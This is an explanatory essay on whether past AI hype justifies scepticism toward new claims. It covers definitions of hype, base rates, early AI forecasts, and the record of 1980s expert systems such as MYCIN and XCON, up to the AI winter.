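# AI hype as a reason for scepticism, and the record of expert systems and self-driving cars

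## What hype means and how it is used as an argument for doubt

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that tries to build machines that can do what people do by thinking, such as playing chess, translating a letter or reading an X-ray. The name goes back to a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Since then, some of the field's researchers and many of the companies that sell its products have engaged in hype, claiming more for their machines than the machines could do or promising results years too early. A number of critics argue that because there has been so much hype, a new claim about AI deserves doubt before anyone has examined the system. Whether this reasoning is good depends largely on what the old claims were and on what exactly the listener doubts.

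### What counts as hype

Hype here means claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence held by the people making them, even if the claims later come true. Published definitions vary, and two of them differ in a useful way.

Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, defines AI hype as any claim about performance, story about capability or description of a system that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. For empirical support, she requires well-designed, reproducible research whose results hold outside the original experiment, and wording that matches what was measured. A researcher who reports "language understanding" because a model scored well on multiple-choice questions claims more than the evidence supports. Theoretical support requires a derivation from mathematics or statistics.

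The philosopher Kristen Intemann defines hype as a problem of communication. All science goes beyond its data to some extent, so doing that is not enough to make a claim hype. In *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* (2022), she describes hype as inappropriately optimistic exaggeration that overstates benefits, or the evidence for them, in a way that hides risks or invites conclusions the evidence does not warrant. Whether the exaggeration is inappropriate depends on the audience and on how bad it would be to be wrong. Enthusiasm that does little harm in a grant application, where expert readers can check it, may do a lot in a newspaper that patients read. A report can also be hype without containing a false sentence. One of her cases is a trial of stem cells in eighteen stroke patients, which could test only whether the treatment was safe. The *Washington Post* gave those limits in its article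 but ran it under a headline about "stunned" researchers and a patient who could walk. Intemann calls the exaggeration of risks alarmism.

The two accounts treat forecasts differently. No reproducible experiment can show what a machine will do in ten years, so on Thais's wording nearly every forecast about AI is hype, including the cautious and gloomy ones. On Intemann's account, a forecast need not be hype if the forecaster has decent grounds and admits the uncertainty. The drawback is that hype becomes partly a matter of values, on which reasonable people can differ. For judging a track record, it seems best to compare each claim with its evidence, as Thais does, while recognising that evidence can be stronger or weaker.

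Writers disagree about whether deception counts as hype. Some have called the blood-testing company Theranos a case of hype, but Intemann classes it as fraud because the company made up what its technology could do. Thais uses a broader definition that includes deception. One of her cases is the Chinese company Baidu, which, she writes, cheated on an image-recognition benchmark for marketing purposes. It helps to keep fraud separate from hype because fraud requires someone who knows the claims are false, whereas a sincere enthusiast can mislead people just as badly without lying.

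Honest error is also different from hype. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reported that experts' predictions about AI looked no different from those of laypeople. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the result to a misread spreadsheet. The column that seemed to identify experts actually recorded how each predictor had arrived at a date. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. They had claimed what they believed their evidence showed, and they had published the data that let Grace find the mistake.

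A forecast can also fail without having been hype. Someone who has good grounds for giving an event a 30 per cent chance has not overstated anything if it doesn't happen. And a demonstration can be genuine but not carry over to other settings. Thais mentions that a tool which predicts disease from medical images may work in the hospital whose images trained it and fail in another. The original result is still valid, but presenting it as a result about hospitals in general is hype.

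### What a claim can be about

Claims about an AI system can concern its present ability, arrival date, reliability or economic value, and each kind needs different evidence. For example, a company's managers might claim that their X-ray program matches a radiologist today on a given set of images, which a test can settle in an afternoon. If they claim that it will do so by next year, only waiting can settle it. Showing that it will go on doing so in any hospital, with blurred images and unusual patients, takes long use in ordinary conditions. Checking whether a hospital that buys it saves money requires looking at the hospital's accounts.

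Writers do not always mean the same thing by "hype". *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophical paper, uses Placani's definition of hype as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance", which is mostly about the present. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats hype as promises about the future, which sometimes lead to breakthroughs but often do not.

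Much overstatement comes from confusing ability with reliability. In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a research community that is used to calling a problem solved once a program does well on a laboratory benchmark. Deep learning, the method behind most current AI, is a form of machine learning, in which programs learn from examples. When the essay was written, machine learning was used mostly to place advertisements and recommend products online, where a mistake does little harm. In medicine or driving, a single failure can be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that engineers in other fields expect to take five or ten years to get from a working prototype to a mass product. A researcher can therefore, in good faith, be right about what a program can do and badly wrong about how reliable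 it is or how soon it will be ready for wide use.

### Priors, base rates and reference classes

The argument from hype uses the ideas of a base rate, a reference class and a prior, which come from probability. Suppose a builder promises to fit a kitchen in six weeks, and you learn that local builders finished five of their last twenty kitchens on time. The base rate is how often promises of this kind have come true, which here is five in twenty, or 25 per cent. The reference class is the set of past cases from which the base rate comes, here the twenty kitchens. A prior is the probability you give to the promise before you consider a particular piece of evidence, such as the cupboards already in the builder's van. If you know nothing else, 25 per cent is a sensible prior.

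This builder may have finished eight kitchens out of ten on time, while builders working in very old houses may have managed one in ten. Because the house is old, either figure could apply. Choosing between them requires a judgement about which past cases resemble yours in the ways that matter, which arithmetic can't provide.

The other complication is that a base rate applies only to a particular question. Nineteen of the twenty kitchens may well be standing today, so the record that makes it reasonable to doubt the promised completion date gives hardly any reason to doubt that the kitchen will be built.

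### The argument in four steps

Luke Muehlhauser studied old AI predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how soon advanced AI might come. He had met the argument in a compact form, Muehlhauser (2016) wrote: the field has a history of repeated over-hype, so today's projections are probably too optimistic as well. Spelled out, it runs like this:

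1. People who made claims about AI in the past systematically overstated them.
2. Present claims come from similar sources, with similar incentives to overstate.
3. A claim from such a source is weak evidence that the thing claimed is true.
4. So a listener should begin from doubt, and stay there until somebody has measured the thing.

If a company's incentives would lead it to announce a breakthrough whether or not it had one, the announcement is weak evidence that the breakthrough is real. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of such evidence as how much more probable the announcement is if the breakthrough is real than if it is not. Intemann adds that people who hype show they are willing to let their audience run risks, which gives good grounds for distrusting them even when nobody believed the hype.

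The argument from hype uses past overstatement to justify a sceptical prior, which is a low starting probability for new claims of AI capability. It does not specify how low that probability should be. In *Self-driving car bets*, a forecaster looked back over seven years of his own AI predictions and decided to put more stock in "certain kinds of skeptical priors", but added that the effect had not been huge.

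The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna draw much stronger conclusions in *The AI Con* (2025). They call "AI" a marketing term and AI hype a con, meant to sell products by making buyers afraid of missing out. They see the same habits in the 1950s and now: huge claims with little empirical support, poor citation, and changing criteria for success. They argue that people should stop talking about intelligent machines, whether in hope or in fear, and ask instead what exactly a given product automates. They count warnings of catastrophe as hype, where Intemann would speak of alarmism. Yet even they accept some machine learning, including spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists which part of a scan needs a closer look, because they consider these uses well scoped and well tested.

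In *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame* (2025), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, questioned forecasts of how soon AI would match Nobel laureates. He began with an earlier forecast. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, predicted that it would outdo radiologists within five years. Nine years later, Marcus knew of no radiologist whom AI had replaced. He compared this forecast, and one of Elon Musk's about self-driving cars, with predictions from two founders of the AI company Anthropic. Dario Amodei had spoken of AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields as early as 2026, and Jack Clark of something similar in late 2026 or early 2027. Marcus doubted very much that AI would conceive and carry out work of that calibre on its own within a few years.

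Marcus makes two arguments of different strength in his essay. The first is the argument from hype, that other people's confident dates were wrong. He could have made this argument whatever AI systems could do in 2025. The second is that Nobel-level science needs sound logic, causal reasoning and originality, which Marcus judged the systems of that year to lack. New tests can strengthen or refute this argument because it is about the systems themselves. In the radiology example, Hinton had talked about who reads scans better, but Marcus responded by pointing to who still has a job, which depends on reliability and economic value as well as ability.

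Narayanan and Kapoor give the most attention to why people overclaim. They write that self-interest plays a part, but that many deep learning researchers believe their own predictions. These researchers assume that one general method will solve any problem given enough examples, and they tend to underrate what doctors or social workers know. Sceptics also told them for decades that their approach could not work, and were proved wrong, so they dismiss new sceptics as uninformed outsiders. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the past does not predict the future, and that success at recognising pictures is no reason to expect success at predicting crime. They therefore doubt only the extrapolation from one kind of problem to another, and accept that the method works where it has been shown to work.

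But if the past does not predict the future, past failures do not predict it either. A critic cannot dismiss the researchers' record of proving doubters wrong and then rely entirely on the researchers' record of missed dates. Each record is a reference class, and using either one as evidence requires some reason to think that the new case resembles the old ones.

In a later essay, *Is AI progress slowing down?* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor come closer to the general argument. They write that industry leaders lack a good track record of predicting AI developments and have incentives that distort what they say. Their example is Ilya Sutskever, who had reason to promote ever larger models while he was at OpenAI and the company needed money. As head of a start-up with far less capital, he had reason to say that this approach was reaching its limits, and they suggest that this may be why he began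 to say so. If they are right, incentives push speakers towards whatever claim helps them, which is not always the optimistic one, and a listener who discounts every claim will sometimes be correcting in the wrong direction.

### The predictions of 1956 to 1973

People who say that AI researchers have always overpromised are usually thinking of a handful of quotations, nearly all from the field's first fifteen years or so.

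The earliest example is a speech Herbert Simon gave to the Operations Research Society of America at a banquet in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He wrote it with Allen Newell, and it was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon said that machines "that think, that learn, and that create" already existed, and that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Within ten years, he predicted, a computer would be the world's chess champion and another would write music that critics found beautiful. The first statement was an extravagant claim about what machines could already do, while the chess forecast set a deadline of 1967. The deadline passed unmet, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. A listener in 1957 would have been right to doubt the date but wrong to conclude that machines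 would never play chess at that level.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptographer, went further than Simon but hedged more. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which puts it between about 1972 and 1989. He expected it to design better machines, in what he called an explosion. In 1962 he named 1978, and by 1970 he had moved to 1994, give or take ten years. Each date was roughly two decades away when he gave it. Because Good called his numbers guesses and gave margins of error, he is a better example of a failed forecast than of hype.

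Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, said cautiously in 1961 that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence within his lifetime. In 1967 he was less careful, writing that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

Muehlhauser checked the original sources of many such statements and found that some of the best known read differently in context. Simon's 1960 claim that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do" is widely quoted as a forecast of human-level AI, but it was part of an argument about economics. Simon went on to say that people would keep their advantage in jobs that require flexibility in rough environments, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face service, and that they would spend more of their time maintaining the automatic systems. The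 technical claim was still far too strong for 1980, but Simon had distinguished ability from economic value, and those who quote him generally leave out the economic part. He seems to have been used to being quoted without context. When a professor wrote to ask for the source of his chess prediction, Simon (1998) gave it and suggested reading the entire article.

The most colourful quotation is also the least reliable. In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, one of the robot's researchers, recalled that nobody had demonstrated anything for Darrach because the team was changing computers, yet Darrach described the robot hurrying from office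 to office. According to a later historian, it could barely manage a straight corridor. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

None of this proves that Minsky was misquoted. He later said he had shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take anything from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky saying so dates from 1981, and Muehlhauser leaves the matter open. The quotation is too doubtful to count as evidence either way. Armstrong and Sotala still cite Darrach's article as an example of the belief that AI is just around the corner, and Grace found Darrach in their data, labelled "expert authority".

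The optimists' forecasts do not seem to have been typical of the field. The best evidence is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in machine intelligence or close to it. Of these, 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50 (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding). The median respondent therefore expected such machines between 1992 and 2022, which was also too early, but much later than a forecast of three to eight years. Almost three quarters expected them later than Simon or Good had suggested. Outsiders could be sceptical too. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, the research director of Bell Labs, answered, "These are nice bets,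 but how long do we have to wait?"

Muehlhauser concludes that the early hype was real, that it peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people commonly exaggerate it. After about 1973, few experts spoke of human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, narrow commercial programs built from specialists' rules. Imagining himself during the early hype, Muehlhauser says he might well have believed it if he had studied the subject for fewer than 15 hours and talked mostly to optimists. With more than 40 hours of study, he thinks he would probably have sided with the doubters. If he is right, knowing something about the machines protected people at the time more than any rule about the reliability of enthusiasts did.

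This evidence gives fair support to the claim of systematic overstatement for a few famous scientists over about fifteen years, but weaker support for AI researchers in general. Most early publications give no dates, and Muehlhauser suspects that doubters had less reason to write theirs down. The evidence on motive is mixed. Some pioneers sincerely believed that whoever understood great chess would understand the core of human thought, a theoretical mistake that had little to do with money. But Patrick Winston of MIT, an AI researcher himself, told *Fortune* in 1982 that in the years when funding was scarce, AI researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

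### What the dated predictions add up to

Quotations alone cannot establish a base rate. Armstrong and Sotala had a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for a machine with human-comparable abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint where the predictor had given a range. The years varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were quite common. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be checked fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which does not support the joke that experts always predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The other old joke, that AI is always about twenty years away, had more support, since roughly a third of the predictions put it 16 to 25 years ahead.

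They also explain why we should expect experts to have little skill at predicting human-level AI. Experts judge well when a task repeats and they soon learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts the first human-level machine gets no feedback until it is too late to improve.

The spreadsheet error invalidates their comparison of experts with laypeople. Armstrong later reclassified the predictions, and Grace published his figures. Of the predictions by people working specifically on general AI, 54 per cent fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 per cent for futurists, 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for everyone else. These percentages come from small samples, but they suggest that people who have staked their careers or reputations on the idea are the most likely to say "twenty years", and that grouping all "experts" together hides this. Muehlhauser found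 that 46 of 65 forecasts from an edited collection came from just three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He found only three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992. The reference class is therefore small and uneven, with far fewer independent cases than 95 entries would suggest.

Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed by 2012, and Armstrong and Sotala found the newer ones uncannily similar to them in how far ahead they looked. AI Impacts, a research group that collects such forecasts, takes this similarity as weak evidence that evidence has little influence on the forecasters. Counting failures can mislead, though, because a prediction that is too early is shown to be wrong when its date passes, while one that is too late can't be shown to be wrong until the machine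 exists. By 1992 the 27 per cent in the 1972 survey had been proved wrong, but nobody could yet judge the answers of the 42 per cent. Until the machine arrives, the record can contain only errors of optimism, so a field whose forecasters erred equally in both directions would look uniformly optimistic for decades.

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that one should greatly increase the uncertainty in any prediction of when AI will come. This gives more probability to both the near and the distant future, whereas adding twenty years to the prediction would only move it later.

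## Expert systems in the 1980s: what was promised and what was measured

The expert systems of the 1980s were on sale and could be tested, unlike the early forecasts of human-level machines, which had no product behind them. Doctors graded the advice of one system, a computer maker estimated how much money another saved, and a researcher later telephoned companies to find out how many of their systems were still running. We can therefore check claims about ability, value and growth separately for this period, and the results differ a great deal.

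### How an expert system works

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, an account by the builders of a medical system, divides an expert system into two main parts. The knowledge base holds facts about a subject and specialists' knowledge of it, written as if-then rules. The inference engine is the code that applies the rules to a particular case, and it can stay the same when the subject changes. A knowledge engineer interviews the specialist, drafts the rules, runs them on test cases and takes the mistakes back to the specialist.

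Suppose a garage wants a program for cars that will not start, and its mechanic supplies three rules:

1. If the headlights are dim, the battery is flat.
2. If the battery is flat and less than five years old, recharge it.
3. If the battery is flat and at least five years old, replace it.

A driver has dim headlights and a seven-year-old battery. The program starts from its goal, finding a remedy, and searches for rules that conclude with one. Rule 2 does, but it applies only if the battery is flat, which the program hasn't yet established. Rule 1 can establish this, so the program displays a question about the headlights. The driver types "yes", and the program records a flat battery and displays a question about the battery's age. Seven years rules out rule 2, so the program applies rule 3, which is to replace the battery. Programmers call this backward chaining because the program works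 back from the goal to the questions. In forward chaining, it starts from the facts it already has and applies every rule that fits them. With either method, the driver can have the program display the rule that led to a question.

The rules cover only what the mechanic thought of. A car with an empty tank has bright headlights, so no rule applies and the driver gets no advice. If the headlights are muddy and look dim, the system wrongly recommends a new battery. *Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985), a report by the market research firm INPUT, warned buyers that expert systems tended to fail near the edge of their narrow subjects and gave no sign of where that edge was. The computer scientist John McCarthy found such an edge in the medical system MYCIN. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, by MYCIN's builders, he entered amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the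 womb, as the source of a sample from a male patient, and the program accepted it. MYCIN had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, but evidently nobody had written one that connected pregnancy with amniotic fluid.

Rules also interfere with each other. Say the mechanic adds a fourth rule: if the battery is flat and the driver left the lights on overnight, recharge it. This is sensible, but it contradicts rule 3 when the battery is seven years old. Somebody will notice the conflict among four rules, but MYCIN had about 450, along with some 1,000 facts in tables. Its builders found that the best way to keep them consistent was to put one person, a "czar", in charge.

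MYCIN's rules could also go wrong together in a less obvious way, because most of them gave degrees of support. Each carried a number called a certainty factor. Write P(h) for the probability of a diagnosis before a finding, and P(h|e) for its probability afterwards. If the numbers had been strict probabilities, which the builders say they were not, the factor for a favourable finding would have been roughly

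(P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)),

which is the share of the remaining doubt that the finding removes. A finding that raises a probability from 0.2 to 0.6 removes half the doubt and scores 0.5. Two favourable factors x and y combine to x + y − xy, so two findings at 0.5 give 0.75. But if the two findings are one fact under two names, the program counts it twice and still arrives at 0.75. Physicians writing the rules had to catch such overlaps themselves. The builders later called their attempt to justify the scheme from probability theory flawed, although it worked well enough to separate likely infections from unlikely ones.

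Expert systems' rules also need upkeep. As batteries improve, five years will eventually be the wrong age in rules 2 and 3. Whoever updates it has to know that the figure appears in both rules and why the mechanic chose it. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, a study of MYCIN, argues that the system's rules rest on a deeper understanding of disease that they leave out, and that writing this down would make the system easier to understand and modify.

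### MYCIN against the specialists

Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who did most to promote expert systems, held that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a highly skilled professional. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, was an unusually good test of this claim. It was designed to advise doctors on antibiotics for severe infections, where treatment often has to begin before the laboratory has identified the cause.

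In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), a physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. Including the treatment each patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions graded all hundred prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written some of them. The prescriptions were in random order and a standard format.

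| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" or better (of 80) | Cases in which most graders accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable cause (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 44.4 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 | 7 | 0 |
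| Resident | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's score of 65 per cent was low, but higher than the specialists' average of 55.5. Experts on meningitis disagreed considerably about these cases. In one of the three cases where MYCIN did not get majority approval from the graders, it had prescribed penicillin for a meningococcal infection, as four of the eight graders had done themselves.

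The study covered only ten cases, and a lead of two ratings out of 80 does not establish that MYCIN was better than the best specialist. The statistical test showed only that the ten prescribers were not all equally good. But the study does support the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists on this task. Although members of the project helped run the study, the outside graders had no way of favouring the program. The result is much stronger evidence of ability than anything the optimists of the 1950s could offer.

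Doctors nevertheless never used MYCIN routinely. Its builders had planned to try it on hospital wards but never did, and they stopped maintaining its medical knowledge in 1978. A consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, some of them about laboratory results already stored on other computers in the same building. The program ran only on machines that hospital wards did not have. It covered too few infections to justify the expense, and doctors at a teaching hospital, who could telephone a specialist, either did not need the help or did not want it. After the first three years, the project could get money for its computer science but not for its medicine. The builders later wrote that they had been "naive" to believe that if they solved an important problem well, others would take up the solution.

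A sceptic in 1979 would have been wrong to say that no computer could prescribe like a specialist, but right to say that hospitals would not be using MYCIN within a few years. The sceptic could have made the second prediction without knowing anything about MYCIN's medical ability.

### XCON's savings and PROSPECTOR's ore

XCON went into daily use. Digital Equipment Corporation sold VAX computers in so many combinations that skilled staff took a long time to work out which parts each order needed and how they fitted together. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* says the company tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job, then turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University. McDermott's *The Formative Years* reports that the company's manufacturing organisation had used his program, then called R1, regularly since January 1980. The program checked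 each order, added what was missing and drew diagrams showing where the 90 or so components should go.

The historian Thomas Haigh recounts what happened to XCON in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM. The first release had 480 rules. Digital boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, and nearly every textbook and magazine article on expert systems repeated the story. By 1989 the company had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and infrastructure of its internal expert systems.

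The $40 million is a company claim, and Digital gained if people believed it, because it sold hardware to firms that wanted their own expert systems. Middlesex University gives a lower figure of $25 million a year for XCON alone, and reports that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy. Both sums depend on what Digital would have spent without the program, which nobody could observe. The 59 staff are better evidence, because a firm seldom pays so many people for years to maintain something useless. If each cost $100,000 a year, the total was about $6 million, which leaves a large net saving on either estimate. The claims left out that few other companies had Digital's combination of a huge volume of orders, a single well-defined task and the money to keep a staff of specialists.

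PROSPECTOR, a system for geologists from the research institute SRI, became famous for one prediction. Its builders reported in *Science* in 1982 that they had given the program survey data from Mount Tolman in Washington State, where a mining company was already exploring. The program marked an area as likely to contain molybdenum, a metal used in hardening steel, and drilling confirmed it. Popular accounts said the program had discovered hidden treasure. Even if the report is taken at face value, one success is weak evidence of skill unless we also know how often the program marked barren ground and how often geologists with the same data would have drilled in the same place. Two of the builders, Peter Hart and Richard Duda, later founded Syntelligence, which sold expert systems for finance. Buyers who trusted it because of the molybdenum were assuming that success on one kind of problem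 carries over to another, the kind of assumption Narayanan and Kapoor object to.

### What the market forecasters expected

The most exaggerated numbers of the period were sales forecasts. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, recalls a forecast of a $4 billion market that was about ten times too high.

Figures from the time suggest that the software business was small. *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), from a Cutter Information Corp. trade newsletter, estimated that American sellers of tools for building expert systems took $87.8 million in 1988 and $104.7 million in 1989, including an allowance for consulting. The editor, Paul Harmon, admitted to a "less than scientific methodology", which consisted largely of asking the sellers, and noted that a rival firm's figures were about twice as high. Neither estimate covers the computers that customers bought or what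 they spent on their own programmers, so the figures are not directly comparable with the $4 billion forecast, but no plausible allowance for this spending brings the total close to it.

The newsletter also compared its forecasts for 1989 with its estimates of what had happened. The forecast for medium-sized tools was 7,000 sales, and the estimate was about 4,500. For mainframe tools the figures were 400 and 237. For tools written in Lisp, the programming language that AI researchers favoured, they were 1,100 and 970, even though products had been added to that category since the forecast. Only tools for specialised tasks did as well as expected. These forecasts looked one year ahead and were made by someone who knew the industry and did not want to look foolish. The errors were overestimates, as one would expect from a person who gets his information from sellers, but they were much smaller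 than a factor of ten. Harmon then announced that "the AI winter is over" and that 1991 and 1992 would be better still.

Other analysts were more careful. Chang (1983), writing with two colleagues for clients of the British consultancy Butler Cox, called expert systems a primitive technique that would not revolutionise data processing in the next five years. In 1985 INPUT told its customers that most of the excitement came from the media, not users. It warned of excessive maintenance and said of the systems that "they may not work, and you may not know it". It also told customers not to dismiss the underlying ideas, since people who overrate a new technology tend to undervalue it later. So buyers could pay for sound advice in the middle of the boom, but a firm's reputation did not guarantee it. Butler Cox (1987) urged senior managers to act immediately or miss their opportunity, just before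 interest began to fall.

### How many systems survived

Famous cases such as MYCIN and XCON cannot show how ordinary expert systems fared. In *A Knowledge-Based Expert Systems Primer and Catalog*, Hillyer (1985) warned readers against judging the field by a few well-known examples. By then, the US Department of Agriculture had an obscure system called PLANTING. According to a display at The Computer Museum, it helped farmers choose machinery and warned them about soil erosion.

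Gill studied ordinary expert systems, starting from a catalogue of commercial applications compiled in 1987. He traced an important subset of them by telephone and collected detailed information on each. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive. His analysis suggested that many systems were short-lived because users had not accepted them, the developers had left, the company had mishandled the move from development to maintenance, or its priorities had changed, rather than because the systems had failed technically or economically.

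The catalogue listed systems that somebody had thought worth publicising, so it left out projects abandoned in the laboratory. The survival rate of everything companies attempted was presumably lower than a third. But there is no comparable figure for ordinary business software of the same age. Companies replace programs all the time, and without knowing how many payroll or stock-control systems of 1987 were still running in 1992, it is hard to say whether a third is bad.

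Managerial and technical causes also overlap. A program that stops working properly when its author leaves has a staffing problem because its rules are hard for anyone else to maintain. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, give examples from eight systems they had helped to build at the Finnish company Nokia. One was meant to capture the design rules of experienced radio engineers. The prototype was fairly easy to make, but updating the rules became a problem, and only the part that let engineers draw circuits on the screen survived. The users of a second system, a project planner, ignored its automatic scheduling and moved tasks by hand. A third configured several hundred telephone exchanges, and Nokia retired it around 1997 because its business in fixed exchanges was shrinking. The third case fits Gill's explanation, but the first two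 suggest that customers wanted something other than the automated expertise they had been promised.

Other surveys differ widely on how common the systems were. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 in use, many of which had cut tasks from days to hours or minutes, but people rarely publish accounts of their failures. In Britain, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins described the working systems they found as relatively simple. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, which surveyed organisations instead of publications, found that British firms made very little use of the technology and often used it for routine jobs.

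The common charge that expert systems were "all hype" fits the sales forecasts and the idea that companies could replace scarce experts cheaply. Someone who doubted those in 1985 would have saved money. Gill says that many well-publicised applications also proved to be all hype. But the charge is false of MYCIN's prescriptions, XCON's daily work and a third of the systems in Gill's survey. By 1985, published evidence already supported the view that a few hundred rules could do a specialist's work on a narrow task.

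### How public money followed the claims

Governments had more money at stake than most companies. In the early 1980s Japan began its Fifth Generation Project, a national effort to build a new kind of computer, with plans for machines that people could address in ordinary language. According to Haigh, Feigenbaum then led a very successful campaign in the United States, warning that Japan would overtake America in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the government invested massively in expert systems. He called for "a kind of space shuttle program" for them. He was also a co-founder of three companies in the field. Britain responded to the same mood with the Alvey programme, and the European Community with ESPRIT.

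The governments making these commitments were largely reacting to each other, though they seemed to have concluded independently that the technology was ready. Japan's plans became the main argument for spending elsewhere, although they reflected Japanese officials' hopes and gave hardly any evidence of whether the machines would work. Anyone who treated each new programme as fresh evidence would have counted the same hope several times, much as MYCIN counted one finding twice when its rules overlapped.

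DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. It promised Congress that the plan would have military uses, and it chose self-driving vehicles as one of the tests. The plan assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use as soon as faster hardware arrived. This assumption was the weak point, because faster hardware would not have supplied missing rules or reduced the problem with mud on the headlights.

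The most ambitious attempt to supply the missing rules was Cyc, which Doug Lenat began at an American industrial consortium in the same years. He wanted to give a computer enough everyday knowledge to keep learning by reading books and newspapers, and estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years. The knowledge base eventually grew to 30 million rules. According to Haigh, Lenat did not achieve his goal, partly because it proved impossible to build a single consistent body of everyday knowledge.

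### The warning of 1984 and the collapse

Some of the warnings came from inside the field. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, which had begun to look like a trade fair, Drew McDermott of Yale (not the John McDermott who wrote XCON) introduced a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI". He spoke of "deep unease" that excessive expectations would end in disaster, and described a worst case five years ahead. In it, Strategic Computing would collapse because its vehicles did not work, the Fifth Generation would lead nowhere, every start-up would fail, large companies would lose interest, and researchers would rename their projects to get money. He said some people were already calling this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war. INPUT reports that Marvin Minsky, at the same convention, called the field "shockingly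 deficient" in theories of how machines learn.

Drew McDermott called his scenario unlikely, but Haigh writes that by the end of the decade it was happening just as described. That is a little too strong. DARPA did abandon its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987. Its speech recognition work had gone well, but other projects had disappointed, budgets were tight, and the agency's leaders quietly moved the money to high-performance computing. Several expert-system companies closed in 1987 and 1988, and the makers of expensive workstations designed for Lisp suffered badly as customers turned to ordinary computers. But companies that sold tools for mainframes did well in 1989, and Cutter Information Corp. estimated that total sales of tools rose that year.

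Most customers had not anticipated the running cost. They had bought expert systems to reduce their dependence on experts, but had to hire new experts to maintain them, at wages the boom had pushed up. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store company records in linked tables. These also began as a bold idea that many thought impractical. University groups and industrial laboratories built impressive prototypes, and start-ups with academic connections sold the results. The database companies prospered, and Oracle became one of the most successful businesses in the world. Someone who judged claims only by the kind of source and its incentives would have had to doubt both technologies equally. To tell them apart, they would have had to ask what a customer needed to do to keep the system running.

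### What disbelief cost

Haigh estimates that the winter lasted about two decades. By 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak in the late 1980s. The Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, went to two AI researchers in 1994, then to no one for work in AI between 1995 and 2010.

Drew McDermott had been right about the names. In 1990 Harmon expected the term "expert systems" to give way soon to "knowledge-based systems". Researchers on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of many simple connections, called their field machine learning or pattern recognition. Their work at the time led to the deep learning systems that brought AI back to prominence in the 2010s. Renaming also distorts the record that the argument from hype relies on. If failures keep the label "AI" while successes are called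 something else, anyone who looks up the record of AI projects will overestimate how often they fail.

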